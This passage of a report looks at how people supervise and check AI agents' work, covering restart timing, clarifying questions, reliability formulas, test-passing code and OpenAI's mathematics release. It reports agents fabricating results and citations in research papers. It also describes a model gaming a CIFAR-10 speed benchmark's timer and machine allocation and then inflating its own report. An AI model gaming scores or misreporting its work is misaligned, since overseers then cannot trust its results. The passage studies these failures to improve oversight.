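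These errors matter when a supervisor has to decide whether to restart an agent. A restart is worthwhile when a fresh run with the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current one. Restarting at the point where the measurements met this condition raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a model had marked a mistake lowered it by three to eight percentage points, partly because the models interrupted runs that were going well.

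The measurements require about 331 continuations per failed run, too many for everyday supervision. Even with them, no single step could be blamed in 30 of the 47 runs, because the agent's chances declined gradually. The study also covers only two open-weight agents on tasks with automatic tests. V(t) describes what the agent can do alone, so a person who supplies a missing fact could still save a run whose V(t) has fallen to zero. The best moment to restart an agent may therefore differ from the best moment to advise it.

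### Warnings while the agent is still working

Everything in the last two sections happens after the run, when the outcome is known, but a supervisor needs a warning sooner. *Failure as a Process* tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could tell from the beginning of a run that the agent could no longer recover. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of lost runs when it knew just the name of the task, and 29% when it also knew the main requirements. It almost never gave a warning while the agent could still recover. Supplying the requirements is an easy improvement, because a monitor can't notice violations of rules it hasn't seen.

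The kind of work also affects how early a warning can come. *CatchBench* (Yue Zhao, Mengyuan Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a method gives a higher risk score to a run that will fail than to one that will succeed. Guessing would score 50%. The methods scored between 53% and 82% on unfinished software runs, but none exceeded 65% on customer-service tasks.

### How many failures before the agent calls an expert

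An agent can also detect that it is failing. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026), an agent in a system called AHCE plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. A subtask counts as failed when it exceeds a maximum number of steps, and the agent calls a human expert once its consecutive failures exceed a threshold. With a threshold of three, it calls after the fourth consecutive failure.

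On the hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with an expert's help. The expert spent an average of 79 seconds on each task, out of about 21 minutes. Both when and how the agent asked for help mattered. The 82% result came from using a model trained to question the expert and turn the answers into a plan. When the expert received only a log of the agent's actions, success was 68% and the expert needed 310 seconds.

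Wang and colleagues then varied the threshold on one hard task, making a stone pickaxe. Raising it from one to three cut the expert's share of total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Success fell sharply only above a threshold of three, so the agent kept most of the benefit with much less help. On an easier task, success stayed at 100% up to a threshold of five.

The expert's share of the run time somewhat exaggerates the saving, because it also falls when the agent takes longer. Eighty seconds of help is 30% of a run lasting four and a half minutes but 10% of a run lasting over thirteen. The expert's time fell as the threshold rose, but on the hard task it levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds. The agent failed in some cases because it did not know certain facts about the game, which it could not learn through more attempts.

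A small calculation shows why a threshold makes sense. Suppose an interruption costs c, another attempt costs w, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. Asking now costs c. Trying once more, and asking only if that fails, costs w + (1 − p)c on average. The extra attempt is worthwhile when

p > w / c

If an interruption costs $30 and an attempt costs $2, the agent should keep trying as long as its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is above 6.7%. Each failure lowers that chance, because it makes it more likely that the agent lacks something essential. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent lacks a necessary fact and can never succeed, and that otherwise half of its attempts work. Its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is 25% at first, 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 5.6% after three, so it should ask for help after the third. If interruptions cost $60, it should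 ask after the fourth. If interruptions cost $30 but failed attempts did damage that raised their cost to $4 each, it should ask after the second.

Calling an expert too early wastes their attention on problems the agent would have solved, while waiting too long wastes the agent's work and may leave it in a position that even good advice can't easily repair. The right number of failures to allow before calling therefore depends on the project, and there is no special reason to use three outside Minecraft. Failures are also easy to count in Minecraft, whereas an agent that misreads a dataset and continues without registering a failure never reaches the threshold.

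Interruptions are a greater burden when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this case and also arrives at thresholds based on the number of failed attempts, which here are failed searches for a missing piece of information. In its model, an agent with more work that doesn't depend on the answer may ask sooner, presumably because it can do that work while it waits. Several such agents can overload the person answering them.

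### Clarifying questions

An agent can prevent a failure by asking a question at the right moment. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of an answer changes during a long task. Answers about the goal lost nearly all their value after the first 10% of the work. Answers about the input, such as which data to use, remained useful until about halfway. Asking any kind of question after the midpoint produced worse results than never asking, perhaps because the agent then had to undo finished work. In 300 further sessions, no leading model asked at the best time. Some never asked, while others asked too much.

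Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, as Anthropic's records showed, but frequency alone doesn't show whether the questions are good. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores both their relevance and their coverage. If P is the share of questions that address a real gap and R is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, the score is

2PR / (P + R)

An agent's questions can be scored on how many gaps in its information they cover, with a lower score when more of them are irrelevant. If there are four gaps, an agent that covers them all with ten questions, four of them relevant, scores 0.57. An agent that asks a single good question scores 0.40, and one that asks four questions and covers three gaps scores 0.75. On coding and database tasks, no leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it achieved with complete information. Some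 models were confidently wrong and never noticed a gap, while others recognised their uncertainty and still made the error. Training a mid-sized model on this score improved both its questions and its results.

Agents do not always do better when they ask more questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because irrelevant answers distracted the agent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models estimated their own accuracy poorly when choosing whether to make a decision or pass it to a person, and that their choices varied widely between models.

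Agents are especially unlikely to ask about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that they asked few questions when a task left its constraints unclear. A supervisor who waits to be asked about permissions will therefore probably step in too late. The paper recommends that users state beforehand which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform, and which changes need approval. This advice is sensible, but the researchers have not tested it.

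### What people choose to check

Supervisors with limited time also have to decide what to check. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), from Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several compare AI answers with the original publications instead of trusting summaries. They worry about small errors in confident prose and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

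Ai2 groups the scientists' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and which files it opened. They can't tell any of this from an answer that looks correct. For example, a scientist can check every reference in a literature review and still not discover that the agent ignored the main opposing study.

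Seventeen people from Ai2's existing network can't represent scientists in general. They also described what they want to check, which may differ from what they do check when they are busy. Users of Claude Code, for example, approve almost all permission requests, probably sometimes by reflex.

Prolific checked whether its agent had been improving the right thing by asking 305 people to compare the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They made 1,507 judgments. The two versions from the unattended search beat the untrained model in 52–53% of comparisons, which could be chance. The two that followed the five-minute conversation won 66% and 60%.

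Human rankings broadly matched the automatic score, but the version with the highest score came second overall with people. A direct comparison between the top two showed no clear winner. Prolific suggests that the score favoured answers resembling those of GPT-4, which had produced the original preference marks, and participants did complain about answers that were too long. An agent that optimises such a score can keep raising it after its work has stopped improving, and nobody watching only the score would notice.

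### Guiding the path or reviewing the result

When a program can check the result, a supervisor can often ignore how the agent reached it. The argument for guiding open-ended research along the way is that its results show too little. A finished paper doesn't show which promising ideas the agent never tried, and no test fails when the work drifts away from the question. Early choices also affect all the work that builds on them. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, a reviewer could have asked for better experiments before one agent spent days on a paper that experts rejected. A supervisor could tell from Prolific's notes, but not from its final score, that the agent had forgotten LoRA.

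Frequent guidance takes away the reason for delegating. Someone who runs four agents and spends fifteen minutes an hour on each has no time left for anything else. Constant advice may also keep an agent from pursuing an idea that its supervisor wouldn't have thought of. And advice can be unhelpful, as when the Pando researchers later asked for ground-breaking ideas.

The two positions conflict less if guidance is rare and well timed. Shen and colleagues found that in 35 of 47 failed runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first change to the code. Together with Gulati and colleagues' finding about goals, this favours carefully checking the agent's understanding of the problem once, before it starts building. Four agents would then need an hour of a person's attention in total, instead of that person's full-time attention.

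However, one early look may not be enough for research. Those measurements come from short coding tasks with a fixed goal. Prolific's useful intervention came after eight hours, when there was a record of failed experiments to reconsider. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching telecom support tickets, also found that agents had trouble proposing unconventional solutions even after they had optimised a system well. People could suggest such solutions later. The same agents often needed help with operational problems, which can occur at any time.

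Software could take over part of this guidance. Prolific proposes that the harness make the agent review its work after a set number of experiments or whenever progress stalls. Since the researcher's request contained no technical idea, an automatic message might have worked just as well. It might also have sent the agent in another poor direction, with nobody to object. Prolific has not yet tested this or compared check-ins at different times and frequencies.

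## How help and checking affect the reliability of finished work

Checking can make a long project much more reliable even if it misses some mistakes. Suppose a project has twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. The chance that the whole project is correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If a person checks every step and fixes 80% of the mistakes, only 1% of steps still contain one, and the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

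More generally, if the agent makes a mistake at a step with probability e, and checks catch and repair a share c of those mistakes, a project of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The formula assumes that repairs always work. If a quarter of them don't, the effective value of c falls from 80% to 60%, and the project succeeds 67% of the time instead of 82%. Adding a second check of the same quality would raise the success rate from 82% to 96%, but only if it missed different mistakes from the first. If both checks miss the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, which is a good reason to be wary of having a copy of the agent review its work.

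The formula also treats mistakes as independent, but they tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands one part of a project often gets related parts wrong. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right in half of its projects and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but without checks 48% of projects succeed instead of 36%. The formula therefore overestimates the number of failures, although failed projects contain more mistakes to repair than it predicts. It also overestimates failures when agents correct themselves, as they did in most of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process*.

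In a real project, it usually matters whether the person checks after each step or only at the end, although the formula gives the same result either way. If the person discovers at the end that step 3 was wrong, the agent may have to redo the 17 steps that followed, and it can make new mistakes in each.

### Code that passes its tests

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether a step is correct, which automatic tests often can't establish. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, provides an early measurement of the problem. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task on the same work and had written tests for it, which the agent could not see.

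The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the projects could have accepted without substantial extra work. Every attempt had at least three of the five problems below.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
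| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

One of the four attempts that passed had its main function wrong. Each of the other problems is easy to fix, but METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a passing attempt usable, about a third of the time the maintainer had taken to do the whole task. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and only four attempts passed. Both projects also have strict standards, so the agent's code might have been good enough for a small internal tool.

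The problem has persisted since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. A March 2026 note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that many solutions that passed SWE-bench, a standard test of software repairs, would not be merged into the real projects. Agents have probably improved since then, because METR's staff recently rated newer models as borderline acceptable on open-ended tasks, but that rating doesn't show how much repair their code still needs.

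### Papers compared with their code and data

A research paper can look finished more easily than a program can, because a wrong number in a paper doesn't cause a crash. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much readers miss when they see only an agent's paper. In the study's system, ResearchArena, an agent receives a field of computer science and short guidelines, then chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. The study tested Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in all at about $9 each.

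An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, an average of 5.59 if ICLR had accepted them and 5.34 if it had rejected them, so Claude Code's papers scored about the same as typical human submissions. The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code, which reduced Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09.

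Some of that fall may come from stricter reviewing, since the second round used different reviewers and included no human papers for comparison. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. Two of them examined each paper together with its files, and they found three main kinds of failure:

- Fabricated results: the paper reports numbers that don't match the output, describes parts of a method that the code lacks, or cites publications that don't exist.
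- Underpowered experiments: the agent used, for instance, one small dataset or one random seed where the claim needed several.
- Plan/execution mismatch: the agent left out a comparison or experiment that it had planned.

The table divides fabrication into its two parts.

| Agent | Paper doesn't match its files | False references | Underpowered experiments | Plan/execution mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
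| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |
| All 117 papers | 38% | 38% | 50% | 24% |

The "fabricated" category is broad. Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons it had never run, but the category also includes wrong settings in the text and real publications cited with incorrect details. Even so, a supervisor who read only the manuscripts could not have noticed most of the mismatches.

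The remedy depends on the failure. Comparing a paper's numbers with the results files is quick, and a program could do much of it. Nearly all of Codex's papers would have passed that check, but two in five still had too little evidence, often because the agent had presented the work as a pilot study. Someone who knows the field needs to judge whether the experiments are adequate, preferably before the agent runs them. More computing power didn't solve the problem. When Codex repeated its work in eight of the fields on much more powerful processors, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

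None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The fabrication rates probably won't last, because all three models now have successors and the large difference between Codex and Kimi Code suggests that developers can reduce fabrication a lot.

A paper may also not match its code even when nothing was fabricated, because an agent revises its text, program and settings many times and may not carry a change in one over to the others. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a tool that looks for such inconsistencies by comparing a paper's claims with its code. The researchers acknowledge that a paper can pass this check and still rest on flawed assumptions or a badly designed experiment.

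People outside the project often lack the material for a thorough check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released random seeds or records of their runs. Without these, someone who reruns the code and gets a different number may be unable to tell whether the original was wrong or the difference is due to chance. The survey also found that 88% disclosed where people could step in, but this doesn't show how often people did.

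### A training record and work done off the clock

An automatic score avoids some of these difficulties if it measures the right thing. In a 2026 test, three models tried to reduce the time it takes to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics processor. The record was 1.98 seconds. Each model made five attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens and no internet access.

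Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Its main idea was to start training on shrunken pictures, which need less computing, and switch to full-sized ones later. Entrants in other image-classification competitions had used this technique, but the public record-holders in this one had not. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record.

Fable 5 also found ways to lower the measured time without making the training more efficient. It prepared the training data before the timer started. It resubmitted the same program many times to increase its chance of running on a faster machine. In one attempt, it added a 60-second pause before the timed section so that the processor could cool down. The scoring program credited Fable 5 with a 22% improvement. After people removed such changes, the gain from its best program was just over a third as large. The other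 two models also exploited the scoring, but less often and less ingeniously.

Finding the real improvement took considerable human work. The testers went through the changes one by one, counted the preparation time for every program, kept the type of machine constant, and ran the best solution 200 times.

In its notes, Fable 5 called changes to the training method "genuine" but did not use that word for the search for faster machines, so an attentive reader of the transcript could have spotted the difference. Its final reports were less dependable. In one, it took credit for program features it had been given at the start and described progress from a 12-second baseline that appears nowhere else in the transcript. An agent that finds a new result without help can evidently still need a lot of help to measure it.

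### OpenAI's October mathematics release

In mathematics, too, agents now produce important results with very little help, and most of the human work comes afterwards. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result on about 9% of them.

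OpenAI made the first corrections within a day of releasing its 722 manuscripts. It withdrew three on 7 October because of a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI also revised fourteen others. They consider such repairs normal in mathematics at this level.

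The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and repairs together to 2.4%. Both figures count only mistakes found within a few days, when few people can have read more than a small part of the collection. They are therefore not error rates, and they could rise a good deal as more mathematicians read the papers.

The mistakes were also not independent, since one wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts. A mathematician with limited time would therefore do best to start by checking the results that many others build on.

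### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof divides an argument into steps so simple that a computer can verify each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, so readers don't have to hunt for sign errors. OpenAI writes its formal proofs in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 results out of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

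Formal checking raises c in the earlier formula to practically 100%, so the number of steps no longer matters. In September, Anthropic's agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of about 13 million lines. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the proof would almost certainly be wrong somewhere. The proof can be trusted because a program checks every line.

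A person still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and decide whether it means the same as the original problem, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would also pass the computer's check. Nobody had yet confirmed this match for OpenAI's results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. Comparing the statements is a much smaller job than checking the proofs, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

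OpenAI has done varying amounts of this checking before publishing. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, which describes work on a set of research problems in February 2026, a researcher gives the number of problems solved "in our estimation". People had supervised the model only lightly, sometimes suggesting that it retry a strategy. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, the model produced a formal proof of all ten results, although people had helped to prepare the manuscripts. In October, when it had hundreds of results to publish, OpenAI released more than half of the manuscripts without a formal proof.

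OpenAI may soon no longer need to release so many manuscripts without formal proofs. Writing formal proofs used to be slow work for specialists, and as recently as May 2026, Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks contained many errors. Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September, but by November they could do it in 30 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math has also formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Human mathematicians also make mistakes that reviewers miss, so it would be unfair to judge OpenAI's manuscripts against a perfect record.

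Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A program can confirm that an experiment ran and that the paper reports its output correctly, but it can't prove that the dataset suited the question, which is a matter of judgment. The papers in ResearchArena needed that kind of judgment most.

### The time that supervision takes

Human checking uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A 2025 randomized trial by METR found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. The 18 software tasks came from projects in the same trial and suggest one reason. A maintainer took 78 minutes on average to do a task, and METR estimated that repairing the agent's attempt would take 42 minutes. Delegating a task would therefore save time only if writing instructions, waiting for the agent and reading its code took less than 36 minutes in total.

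By contrast, METR reports from newer data that recent models speed developers up materially, but that its trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the results will show no saving.

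Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who would need an hour by hand for each of three tasks might give all three to agents and have them finished after two hours. Each task then takes twice as long, but the developer gets three hours' work done in two. So METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one measured in the raw data, and it is changing how it runs these studies.

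Whether a particular check is worth the time depends on how often the agent is wrong. If a check takes k minutes, and an undetected mistake would cost L minutes of work later, the check pays off when

e × c × L > k

If an agent is wrong at 5% of steps, a ten-minute check of one step that catches 80% of mistakes is worthwhile when a missed mistake would waste more than 250 minutes, or about four hours. If the agent is wrong at only 1% of steps, a missed mistake would have to waste almost 21 hours to justify the same check. People therefore have good reason to check better agents less often, but the mistakes that remain are then less likely to be noticed early.

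Such a calculation can easily leave out some of the human time involved. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" in their agents' work, and anyone who cleans up careless code months later will probably not record that time as supervision.

### When human help makes the work less reliable

A supervisor can also turn a correct step into a wrong one. Let d be the share of correct steps that the supervisor spoils, through bad advice or an unnecessary repair. The chance that a step ends up correct is then

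(1 − e)(1 − d) + e × c

and the supervisor does more good than harm only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × d. With the original figures, that means spoiling fewer than about 4.2% of the correct steps. A supervisor who spoils 2% of them still helps, but raises the success rate of the twenty-step project from 36% to only 56%, instead of 82%.

The same supervisor would make a better agent less reliable. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes the project 82% of the time alone, but only 64% of the time with a supervisor who catches 80% of its mistakes and spoils 2% of its correct steps. The 2% is invented, and experts may well do better in their own field. But people who learned to supervise a weaker agent could easily keep overruling a stronger one out of habit. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, restarting an agent at a point that a model had wrongly marked as a mistake lowered its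 chance of success.

Even non-technical advice can backfire. In the CIFAR-10 test, the harness prompted the agent to keep improving its solution until it had used up its budget. In several attempts, Fable 5 had already called its work complete, and it started some of its exploits in the message right after such a prompt. Encouragement to continue helped agents find new results in cryptography and mathematics, where someone could verify the outcome. But when the scoring has a loophole and the agent has run out of honest ideas, the same encouragement gives it a reason to look for the loophole.

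Approving work without reading it does harm less directly. Suppose the supervisor of the twenty-step project reads only a quarter of the steps carefully and approves the others by reflex. The checks then catch 20% of the mistakes instead of 80%, and the project succeeds 44% of the time. The record still shows twenty approvals, so a colleague may reasonably assume that the work needs no further check. The risk is realistic because users of Claude Code approve almost all permission requests.

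Agents can also produce more work than careful reviewers have time to read. Signal Desk, summarizing a report by The Verge, says that more than three dozen mathematicians described OpenAI's October release in terms such as overwhelming and unprecedented, and that the release may take years to understand. If an expert needed one week to check each manuscript, the 419 without a formal proof would take one person over eight years. Few people are qualified to check any given manuscript, and those who do have less time for their own research.

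AI reviewers can't yet replace human checkers in fields without formal proofs. The manuscript-only reviewer in ResearchArena favoured accepting 76% of the human papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a paper this reviewer favours has about a 41% chance of being one the conference would accept, which is only a little better than the 32% chance for a paper picked at random.
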